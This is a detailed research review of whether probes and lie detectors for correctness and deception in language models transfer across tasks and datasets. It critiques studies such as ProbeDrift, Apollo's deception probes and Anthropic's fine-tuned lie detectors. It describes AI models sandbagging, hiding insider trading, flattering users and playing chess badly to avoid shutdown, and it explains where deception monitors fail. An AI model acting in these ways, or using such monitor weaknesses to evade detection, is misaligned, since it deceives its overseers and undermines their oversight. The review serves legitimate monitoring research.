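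A label can become less reliable when the task changes, even if its name stays the same. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) mostly labels outputs with AlignScore, a program that estimates whether an output is factually consistent with a reference answer. One of the researchers judged 50 pairs of outputs from each of three datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, AlignScore's agreement with these judgements was 0.84 for science questions and for trivia, but 0.32 for news summaries. A probe trained on trivia and tested on summaries is therefore also scored against noisier labels.

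If a task is a question and its possible labels, only a new question is a new task. But researchers use the word more loosely. Hupkes and colleagues note that they apply it both to established problems and to small parts of them, such as using "any" and "ever" grammatically. A claim that a probe "generalises across tasks" can therefore mean very different things.

### The argument

The case against using a new task as a stand-in for changed data has five premises:

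1. A change of task usually alters topic, format, length and difficulty together, and often the labelling rule, so researchers can't trace a failure to one of them.
2. Where the labelling rule changes, a failure may be correct behaviour.
3. A success may depend on something the two datasets happen to share, such as a prompt template.
4. The changes that a deployed detector meets usually leave its task fixed.
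5. A detector's performance under one kind of change is a poor guide to its performance under another.

If all five premises hold, passing or failing a new task does not predict how a detector will do on changed data for its own task. The first four are not enough, because they leave open the possibility that robustness is a general trait and that probes that handle one change well tend to handle all changes well. A cross-task test would then be a noisy measure of something useful. The fifth premise rules this out, but it has the weakest evidence of the five.

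### Many changes at once

A probe that predicts whether a model's output is correct might have an AUROC of 0.90 on trivia answers and 0.60 on news summaries. The summaries cover other topics, are longer, depend on a source text, can be partly right, and have less reliable labels. Because all five factors changed at once, the two scores can't separate their effects. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could have the model answer the same trivia questions in a full paragraph.

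A test can also be severe without a new task. David and colleagues left each of their 29 datasets out of training in turn, but the task was always to decide whether a prompt was malicious. On one dataset, APIGenMT, all five probe designs were right less than 3% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a drift in the scale of the scores, a more specific diagnosis than a test on a new task would usually allow.

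### When the correct label changes

Hupkes and colleagues describe a sentence whose correct label is negative for sentiment but positive for toxicity. "You are all idiots" would be one such sentence. They point out that if the same example has contradictory labels in training and testing, it is unclear what would count as good generalisation.

The formula for noisy labels also shows what such a test measures. Suppose a classifier has accuracy *a* on question A, and the correct answers to questions A and B differ on a share *e* of examples. If its mistakes are equally common whether or not the two answers agree, its accuracy on question B is

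*e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

Let A be "is this comment negative?" and B "is this comment toxic?" The result depends on how many of the negative comments in the test set are merely polite complaints:

| | Answers agree on 76% of comments | Answers agree on 40% of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on A | 76% | 40% |
| Right on 80% of A | 66% | 44% |

In the second column, the worse sentiment classifier gets the better toxicity score. The perfect classifier's low score does not mean that it generalises poorly, just as a low score under a revised guideline would not.

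Language models often avoid this problem because someone specifies the task. According to Hupkes and colleagues, researchers usually do this by training the model further on the new task or by adding something to the input, such as a prompt, that indicates the task. Neither method is available for a probe with fixed weights, so evidence that language models adapt well to new tasks is not evidence that such a probe will.

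### Perfect transfer under one template

A success can be equally hard to interpret. In *Rift*, a single-author preprint, Nyoma (2026) trained linear probes to separate lies from honest answers in a small Qwen model, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. He trained a probe on each topic and tested it on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000.

All the lies came from the same role-play template, which began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A classifier that recognised only the template would also score 1.000 in all six tests. Nyoma points out this problem himself. The experiment changed the topic but kept this difference in prompts, which was the feature most likely to reveal the answer. Each test also had only 12 facts, so it could easily have missed an occasional error.

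He then added a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. He used three models from different families for this. To make their activations comparable, he described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts. The table shows mean AUROCs.

| Template | Tested on the same model | Tested on another model |
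|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | – | 0.933 |
| Different from training | 0.873 | 0.821 |

Changing the template lowered probe performance by about 0.11 across models. The probes still worked to some extent, so they had learned more than the wording of one template. However, both templates instruct the model to deceive, and a probe could also detect that instruction.

Length is another problem, because the role-play prompts were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between two of the model families stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. But a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means its ranking was reversed. He lists as unresolved whether the probe had relied on length or the padding had disturbed Phi-3.

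### What changes in use

A bank's scam probe will be used on new scams, new customers and new chat formats, but its task will still be to detect scams. Hupkes and colleagues likewise write that, in language technology generally, natural settings more often call for generalisation across domains, such as topics, genres and levels of formality, than across tasks.

An important exception is a monitor that estimates whether a general-purpose assistant's outputs are correct. The assistant may answer a trivia question, summarise a report and write a program within the same hour, so a change of task is ordinary distribution shift for the monitor. Testing it on summaries after training it on trivia is realistic if the assistant's users ask for summaries. The largest study of probes under a change of task is about monitors of this kind.

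### ProbeDrift

Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's output is correct. Their framework, ProbeDrift, has five settings, which they arrange from the least to the most out-of-distribution. Every setting uses 1,800 training examples. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the settings are:

| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | TriviaQA |
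| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, six of questions and three of summaries |
| One same-task dataset | MedQUAD, a set of medical questions |
| Several different-task datasets | 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One different-task dataset | SamSum, a set of chat summaries |

They score a probe with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Someone discards the model's outputs one at a time, starting with those the probe is least sure about, and tracks the average correctness of the outputs that remain. If the probe is good, correctness rises quickly. The PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for random and for perfect discarding:

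PRR = (area for probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

If two of four answers are right, perfect discarding removes the two wrong ones first, and the average correctness of the remaining answers is 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1. The mean of these values, 0.79, serves as the area. Random discarding stays at 0.5 on average. A probe that discards a wrong answer, a right one, the other wrong one and then the other right one gives 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. Its PRR is (0.67 − 0.50)/(0.79 − 0.50) ≈ 0.57, while its AUROC is 0.75. A PRR of 0 is chance level, and a negative PRR is worse than chance. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when outputs can be partly correct.

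The strongest probe overall was SAPLMA, a small neural network, applied to activations from the middle layer of the base model. The next table gives its PRR on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with each figure averaged over three test sets. The short answers average about two words and the long ones 37. The last row uses the probability that the language model assigned to its own output instead of a probe.

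| Training data | Llama, short | Gemma, short | Llama, long | Gemma, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One same-task dataset | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several different-task datasets | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One different-task dataset | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (output probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

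On short answers, changing the task hurt results less than changing only the dataset, the reverse of the assumed order. Training on one dataset of summaries gave better results on questions than training on one dataset of questions, by 0.06 on Llama and 0.10 on Gemma. This held on both models for nine of the 11 methods that Stacey and colleagues compared, all except two versions of Uhead, a probe that reads attention patterns and token probabilities. On long answers the results were mixed, and most methods were close to chance in every shifted setting.

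### How firm is the reversal?

The comparison depends on two training datasets. For every question-answering test set, the same-task dataset is MedQUAD and the different-task dataset is SamSum. Stacey and colleagues average over several test sets to limit the influence of any one dataset, but this can't remove the peculiarities of MedQUAD and SamSum themselves. The results also vary between test sets. These are the PRRs for the same probe on Llama:

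| Test set | Trained on MedQUAD | Trained on SamSum |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Without CoQA, the averages would be 0.37 for MedQUAD and 0.34 for SamSum, and the reversal on Llama would disappear. CoQA's questions are about a passage the model has just read, and a chat summary also depends on a supplied text. This may be why SamSum was the better preparation for CoQA. If so, working from a supplied text mattered more there than whether the task was question answering or summarization.

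The main results also come from one random seed per probe. When probes were trained on several different-task datasets, their average score over three datasets had a standard deviation of 0.05 across five seeds. Stacey and colleagues give no such figure for the two settings with a single training dataset. If the standard deviation is similar in those settings, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about √2 × 0.05 = 0.07. The gap of 0.06 on Llama could then easily be due to chance, and the gap of 0.10 on Gemma is only slightly stronger evidence. Agreement between nine methods strengthens the evidence, but the methods share the same training and test examples, and several are variants of one another.

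ProbeDrift undermines the assumption that a change of task must be more severe than a change of dataset, but it doesn't establish that a change of task is milder. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of shift combine several factors, because response length depends on the task and dataset, and a new task usually brings a new domain and level of difficulty.

Another of their methods gives indirect evidence that the same-task dataset was not close to the test data. It combines the SAPLMA probe with the output probability, but ignores the probe for any test example that is further from the training data than the median training example is. On short answers, its score was identical to that of the output probability alone, whether it was trained on MedQUAD or on summaries. One would expect this if nearly all the test questions were beyond the distance cutoff in both cases.

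Other studies have found the usual order of severity. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently to new domains, for example from factual questions to mathematics. The order seems to depend on the datasets, so researchers have to measure it.

### Two benchmarks for code

Klassert ran cross-task and cross-domain tests side by side. His probes predict whether a program written by a language model will pass its tests. The benchmarks are LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench, which contains problems that require software libraries. The probes predict the same thing on both, so his cross-task test is a change of dataset. The table shows AUROCs, including one for a probe trained on the target data.

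| Base model | Direction | On the old benchmark | On the new benchmark | Target-trained probe | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Algorithms → libraries | 0.903 | 0.648 | 0.684 | 0.036 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Algorithms → libraries | 0.861 | 0.597 | 0.653 | 0.056 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Algorithms → libraries | 0.891 | 0.584 | 0.641 | 0.057 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Algorithms → libraries | 0.854 | 0.615 | 0.731 | 0.116 |
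| Qwen3-Coder | Libraries → algorithms | 0.684 | 0.824 | 0.903 | 0.079 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Libraries → algorithms | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.861 | 0.127 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Libraries → algorithms | 0.641 | 0.777 | 0.891 | 0.114 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Libraries → algorithms | 0.731 | 0.741 | 0.854 | 0.113 |

Probes trained on algorithm problems had an AUROC 0.24 to 0.31 lower on library problems, but most of that drop was not due to transfer, because probes trained on library problems did little better on them. In the other direction every score rose, even though the transfer loss, measured against probes trained on the target problems, was larger for three of the four models. The difference in difficulty was enough to make the raw scores misleading, even though the question was the same throughout.

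For the cross-domain test, Klassert left out one area of programming at a time, such as cryptography or networking, and trained on BigCodeBench problems that did not use it. Averaged over seven areas, the change in AUROC ranged from a loss of 0.020 to a gain of 0.022, depending on the base model. These losses are smaller than the cross-task ones, as expected. But he compared each area's score with the score for the whole benchmark, so a gain may mean only that the area was easy. In both kinds of test he reported the best of six ways of reading the tokens, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

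A company might be choosing between these base models for a coding assistant whose users will start to call unfamiliar libraries. On the algorithms-to-libraries test, Qwen3-Coder had the smallest transfer loss and Olmo had the largest. When Klassert left out programming areas, Olmo's average loss was slightly smaller than Qwen3-Coder's (0.018 and 0.022, counting gains as zero), and Nemotron's was almost zero. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but here the cross-task ranking would not have helped the company choose.

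### Is robustness a general trait?

The fifth premise is an empirical claim, and *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes a direct way to test it. The method fine-tunes a language model on one dataset and scores successive versions of it on several out-of-distribution test sets. Better versions tend to score higher on every test set, which would make any two test sets look related. To correct for this, the method predicts each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score, then measures the correlation between the prediction errors on one test set and those on another.

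ProbeDrift's published scores allow a cruder check without that correction. On short answers, the correlation across the 11 methods between the leave-one-out score and the score after training on one different-task dataset is about 0.45 for Llama and −0.04 for Gemma. If robustness were a general trait, both should be clearly positive. With so few methods, though, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with anything from a slightly negative relation to a strongly positive one. The data are too limited to justify using cross-task scores to rank probes for other purposes, or to rule out a weak general trait.

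### What cross-task tests are good for

Cross-task tests are easy to set up because labelled datasets for other tasks already exist. This is the most practical argument for them, but it supports running more tests of every kind. Leaving out a dataset for the same task also uses existing labels, and adding typing errors takes only a short program.

A better argument is that cross-task tests can expose weaknesses that milder tests miss. Stacey and colleagues compared a probe that averages the activations over all the tokens of an answer with one that reads only the last token. Their PRRs were almost the same in-distribution, 0.58 and 0.57, and were also close under leave-one-out. After training on different tasks, the averaging probe scored 0.25 and the last-token probe 0.09. Averaging was also more robust when the researchers repeated this test on other language models. A developer with no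 other reason to prefer one design could sensibly use this result to choose.

Stacey and colleagues recommend that researchers test both near and far shifts, for example with leave-one-out and training on another task. Of the earlier papers they surveyed, 54% tested only one type of shift. Their advice is compatible with the case against substituting cross-task tests for nearer ones, because they recommend using both.

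A cross-task test is most informative when the probe must detect the same property in both tasks, the datasets share no template, and a probe trained on the target task provides a reference. A pass is then good evidence that the probe does not depend on one dataset's quirks, and a failure is a reason to vary topic, length and format one at a time. But a bank can't use the test to estimate how many scams its probe will miss once customers start pasting in long letters.

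A change of task is a stronger test when a researcher claims that a probe detects a general property, such as truth or deception, wherever it occurs. Such a probe should work across topics, formats and activities, so a failure is direct evidence against the claim, provided that the labels still refer to the same property and the activations still encode it.

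## Tests of a general truth or deception signal

Some researchers claim that a language model has one internal direction for truth, correctness or deception, whatever the subject. If they are right, some vector *v* gives a score *v* · *h* that tends to be higher for true statements than for false ones, whether the statements are about chemistry, football or arithmetic. A cross-task test suits this kind of claim.

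If there is a general truth or deception signal, a probe trained on one subject should rank examples from another well above chance, and nearly as well as a probe trained on that second subject. Training on more subjects should also help with a new one, because the quirks of separate datasets should partly cancel out while the common direction remains.

If a probe fails to transfer, that is stronger evidence against that particular probe than against the existence of *v*, because training may have found a different vector that separated the training data equally well.

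### Right and wrong answers in seven datasets

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested whether a general signal distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets, and another language model judged the answers. For each dataset, they trained a logistic-regression probe on last-layer activations at the token that ends the answer, then tested it on the other six.

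The probes transferred well among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts. They mostly failed to transfer between these datasets and biology questions (BioASQ) or arithmetic problems (GSM8K and SVAMP). Probes trained on six datasets also always did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, which would be unexpected if the six shared a direction with it. A more complex classifier with 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

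A direction that works on every dataset used to train it may combine directions that are each specific to one dataset. A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than seven separate probes, but adding up the seven separate weight vectors worked about as well. With thousands of dimensions, the arithmetic vector in such a sum can separate right from wrong answers on an arithmetic problem while the other six add mostly noise. Showing that a direction is general therefore requires testing it on a dataset that wasn't used in training.

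Azizian and colleagues also measured how the failure would affect a monitor meant to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a new task. With ordinary thresholds, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried for setting thresholds lowered the average to 9%, but the share of right answers accepted also fell, from 52% to 24%.

### Comparing probes by angle

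To explain these failures, the researchers compared the probes' weight vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*)/(|*u*| |*v*|)

where |*u*| is the length of *u*. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96.

Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and NQ probes had one above 0.7. The more similar two probes were, the less AUROC they lost on each other's data, with a correlation of 0.59. This correlation can't establish that low similarity caused the drops, as Azizian and colleagues claim, because a change of topic or format could both change the weight vector's direction and reduce transfer. Similarity also explains only about a third of the variation. The reported *p*-value of 0.00004 matches a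 calculation that treats all 42 transfers as independent, although they come from only seven probes.

"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for probes with these cosines. Two random vectors with 3,584 dimensions, the size of this model's activations, have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time, so probes with a cosine of 0.3 are far more similar than random vectors usually are. A fairer baseline would be probes trained on the same datasets with unrelated labels, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others.

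Even a cosine near zero would not prove that two probes lack a shared signal. Suppose both weight vectors contain the same general part *g*, and each also has a part of its own that is *r* times as long and at right angles to everything else. Their cosine is then

1/(1 + *r*²)

With *r* = 3 it is only 0.1, although both probes contain all of *g*. The separate parts may be shortcuts or random error from training on too few examples.

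Two probes can also read the same signal from different numbers in *h*. Suppose two of these numbers each equal the same truth signal, with variance 1, plus independent noise with variance 0.25. A probe that uses only the first number and one that uses only the second have a cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 1/1.25 = 0.8. This weakens the study's argument from sparse probes, where the researchers forced most weights to zero and found that most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the remaining ones. Such training picks a few numbers from among many near-substitutes, so small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps.

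### Dissimilar directions that still transfer

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took about 50 multiple-choice questions, attached each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the end. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right answer, then averaged these differences over the questions to get a direction. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose activation had the highest dot product with this direction.

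In two of the small models, the direction from ARC, a set of school science questions, had a cosine below 0.16 with the directions from MMLU biology and from TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The researchers conclude that models represent different notions of correctness in nearly independent subspaces. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer the model gives the highest probability.

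| Test set | Source of the direction | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | ARC | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU biology | MMLU biology | 0.0 | +7.7 | – |
| MMLU world history | ARC | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | ARC | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | +6.4 | −4.7 | −16.4 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

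In Qwen, the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points, while biology's own direction, which is almost orthogonal to it, did not help at all. The biology direction was probably estimated poorly, because MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 examples per subject. If so, the low cosine similarity between the two directions is little evidence about how the model represents biology.

The task in HellaSwag is to pick the most plausible ending of a passage rather than the true answer. Failure on it is therefore evidence against a general signal for "good answer" but hardly evidence against one for truth. For Llama, the loss is smaller than it looks, because HellaSwag's own direction lost 16 points too.

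The TruthfulQA result is harder to reconcile with the general claim, because its label does refer to truth. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction gained 25 to 37 points less than the TruthfulQA direction. Some of that advantage might come from wording, if the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to sound like corrections. A text-only baseline would help check this.

A change in answer format alone may be enough to stop a direction from transferring. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five free-form answers to each trivia question and used the ARC direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. The questions were still factual, but the answers were full sentences of varying length instead of short options. The researchers attribute the result to the format and suggest calibrating on answers written in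 the same way, which they leave to future work.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the format similar in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. Their language model writes long reasoning with several intermediate answers, and a small classifier uses the activation at the end of each step to predict whether that step's answer is right. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles. The table shows AUROCs.

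| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| The test dataset itself | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes do not transfer reliably between logic and mathematics, but the last row suggests better transfer than that. The probe trained on logic puzzles lost 0.05 on GSM8K, 0.10 on MATH and nothing on AIME. The MATH probe scored 0.63 on logic, only 0.04 below a probe trained on logic. Some useful information carried over, perhaps a sign of the model's confidence. However, the logic probe's scores were much less reliable as probabilities. On GSM8K, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.17 for the logic probe and 0.05 for the probe trained on GSM8K.

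### Deception probes on new datasets

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) reports the most encouraging result on deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, then tested them in more realistic situations, such as a model hiding insider trading from its manager. The AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were between 0.96 and 0.999.

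An independent replication, posted on a forum in 2026, reproduced these figures from Apollo's released scores. It also included new probes trained on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo's datasets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). On held-out examples from the dataset a probe was trained on, the mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. It fell to 0.468 across 30 tests on datasets the probes weren't trained on.

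Only 11 of the 30 scores were below 0.5, although that average makes the probes look as if they were guessing. The five probes that moved from role-play to sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, so all five usually ranked the deceptive answers below the honest ones. Without those five, the mean is 0.52.

The experiment does not contradict Apollo's result for the 70B model. That model wrote all the responses, so the smaller models were processing off-policy text. In the sandbagging data, most deceptive answers were also to questions from one benchmark and most honest answers to questions from another, so the benchmark alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946. A probe could therefore score well within this dataset without detecting deception, and the same-dataset AUROC was at least 0.99 even for the smallest model.

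A follow-up by the same researcher compared the original probes, which averaged activations over the whole response, with new ones that averaged over only its last four tokens. It trained both on role-play and tested them on sandbagging in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A second version of the test data replaced each response with a fixed sentence that stated only the selected answer.

| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence |
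|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

With the original responses, changing which tokens the probe averaged moved the AUROC from strongly reversed to slightly better than chance. Using the fixed sentence instead improved one probe and worsened the other. It also removed the reasoning on which each response's label was based, so the second column is hard to interpret as a test of deception. The first column alone shows that a reversed ranking can result from how the probe reads the activations and need not reflect how the model represents deception.

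### More kinds of lies

Besides its eight-style experiment, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested transfer between three datasets: false answers to factual questions, role-play that requires deception, and answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own dataset. The table shows how each probe did on the other two, for four sizes of Gemma 3.

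| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| False answers | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | False answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | False answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
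| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Mean | | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.418 |

These results rule out a probe that works on all three datasets regardless of which one it is trained on. But transfer depended heavily on direction. In the 4B model, the probe trained on role-play reached 0.874 on false answers, while the probe trained on false answers reached only 0.512 on role-play. The angle between the two probes' weight vectors is the same in either direction, so it can't explain the difference. Role-play may have been better training data, perhaps because its scenarios were more varied.

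Kumar attributes the failures to geometry rather than layer choice, because retraining the probes at the target dataset's best layer did not help on average. This conclusion is uncertain because his analysis uses mean AUROCs of 0.711 at 12B and 0.602 at 27B for the original layers, but the scores in the table average 0.575 and 0.418.

Another reason he gives for rejecting a single deception direction is that probes using only the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, had AUROCs of just 0.61 to 0.80 on false answers. But that direction need not be the one that best separates the classes. An ordinary linear probe also scores texts along a single direction, *w*, and it ranked the same answers almost perfectly. The low scores for the first component therefore aren't evidence against a single direction, though the transfer table is.

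In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, including ones where models flatter users, play chess badly to avoid a threatened shutdown, or invent a reason for an answer they copied from a hint. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a conversation contained a lie. These detectors face the same problem as probes, although, like guard models, they are not probes.

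AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any training, and combining more datasets in training did not raise it. Detectors transferred better between lies that were similar on the surface. For example, a detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked well on deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

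### Three readings of the failures

The failures could mean that models have no general signal for truth or deception, that they have one and the probes missed it, or that the datasets use the same word for different things.

If probes miss a general signal because each learns its own dataset's quirks, combining datasets should improve transfer. In the earlier example, where each weight vector is *g* plus a separate part three times as long, one probe has a cosine of 0.32 with *g*, and the average of six has a cosine of 0.63. Neither Azizian and colleagues nor Hopkins and colleagues saw the predicted improvement. That favours the view that there is no general signal, at least in the models and layers they used. However, averaging removes only quirks that differ between datasets. If most of the datasets share a quirk, such as an instruction to deceive, the average will contain it as well as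 *g*.

The best evidence for a missed signal comes from Yoo and Skapars (2026), *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Apollo's role-play data and tested it on three other Apollo datasets. In one, the model reports to its manager after insider trading; in another, it answers a direct question about the trade; and in the third, it sandbags.

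The researchers first found the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most. They then selected a small set of these, adding at each step the component that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. The probe's weights always came from role-play, but the researchers used labelled target examples to choose its components. They evaluated each choice on target examples they had not used to make it.

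| Probe | Trading report | Direct question | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |
| Target-trained, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

With 8 to 15 components, the role-play probe did nearly as well as a target-trained one on the trading reports and sandbagging. So the role-play data contained the information needed for these tests, mixed with features that made the probe less accurate on them. As Yoo and Skapars say, this result is an upper bound on transfer, because someone monitoring for a new kind of deception would not have labels for it.

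The useful components may differ between datasets rather than form one general deception signal. Applied to all the target data, the method selected 13, 7 and 14 components for the three datasets, and only five components appeared in more than one selection. If selections of those sizes had been drawn at random from 100 components, three or four components would have appeared in more than one on average.

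The language model selected components without using the target labels. It was given the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast between them, and rated how well that contrast would carry over to other situations. Using only the top-rated components closed 78% of the gap on the trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. This is promising for the missed-signal reading, although it comes from one base model and one source dataset.

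In the first row of the table, transfer from role-play to sandbagging gave an AUROC of 0.606. The forum replication got 0.157 with the same base model and datasets from the same collection. Both studies averaged over the response, but they used different layers and differed in other ways. A single transfer score is therefore weak evidence about what a model represents.

### Do the labels mean the same thing?

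A model told to play a company's spokesperson may deny a product fault because it is acting a part. Annotators could disagree about whether that is a lie or fiction. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the role may change what the model treats as true while playing it. Their labels were hard to settle in general. About a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information, and GPT-5 agreed with a human on 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the category, in samples of ten or fewer.

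Random label errors can't explain the whole gap, because the detectors reached 0.95 on familiar lies with labels from the same process. Errors that follow a pattern within each setting could explain it, since a detector would learn the pattern. But a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked whether there had been a lie. The labelled lies must therefore have something in common that a capable model can recognise, though in some settings the system prompt openly told the model to lie, which makes the lies easy to recognise.

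Many deception probes may detect the instruction to deceive, which would explain why Kumar's probes scored failed lies as highly as successful ones. He points out that such a probe could still help identify when a model has been told to deceive. It would be poor at detecting deception by a model that hasn't been told to deceive, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

To separate the two, researchers could test a probe on all four combinations of instruction and behaviour:

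| | The answer is a lie | The answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| Told to lie | Both kinds of probe flag it | Only an instruction detector flags it |
| Not told to lie | Only a lie detector flags it | Neither flags it |

Most of the deception datasets for probes are built to contrast the top left cell with the bottom right, and the two kinds of probe give the same answers in both cells. Training a probe on one such dataset and testing it on another therefore can't distinguish the two kinds, as happened in Nyoma's experiment, so even perfect transfer would not show that the probe had learned to detect deception.
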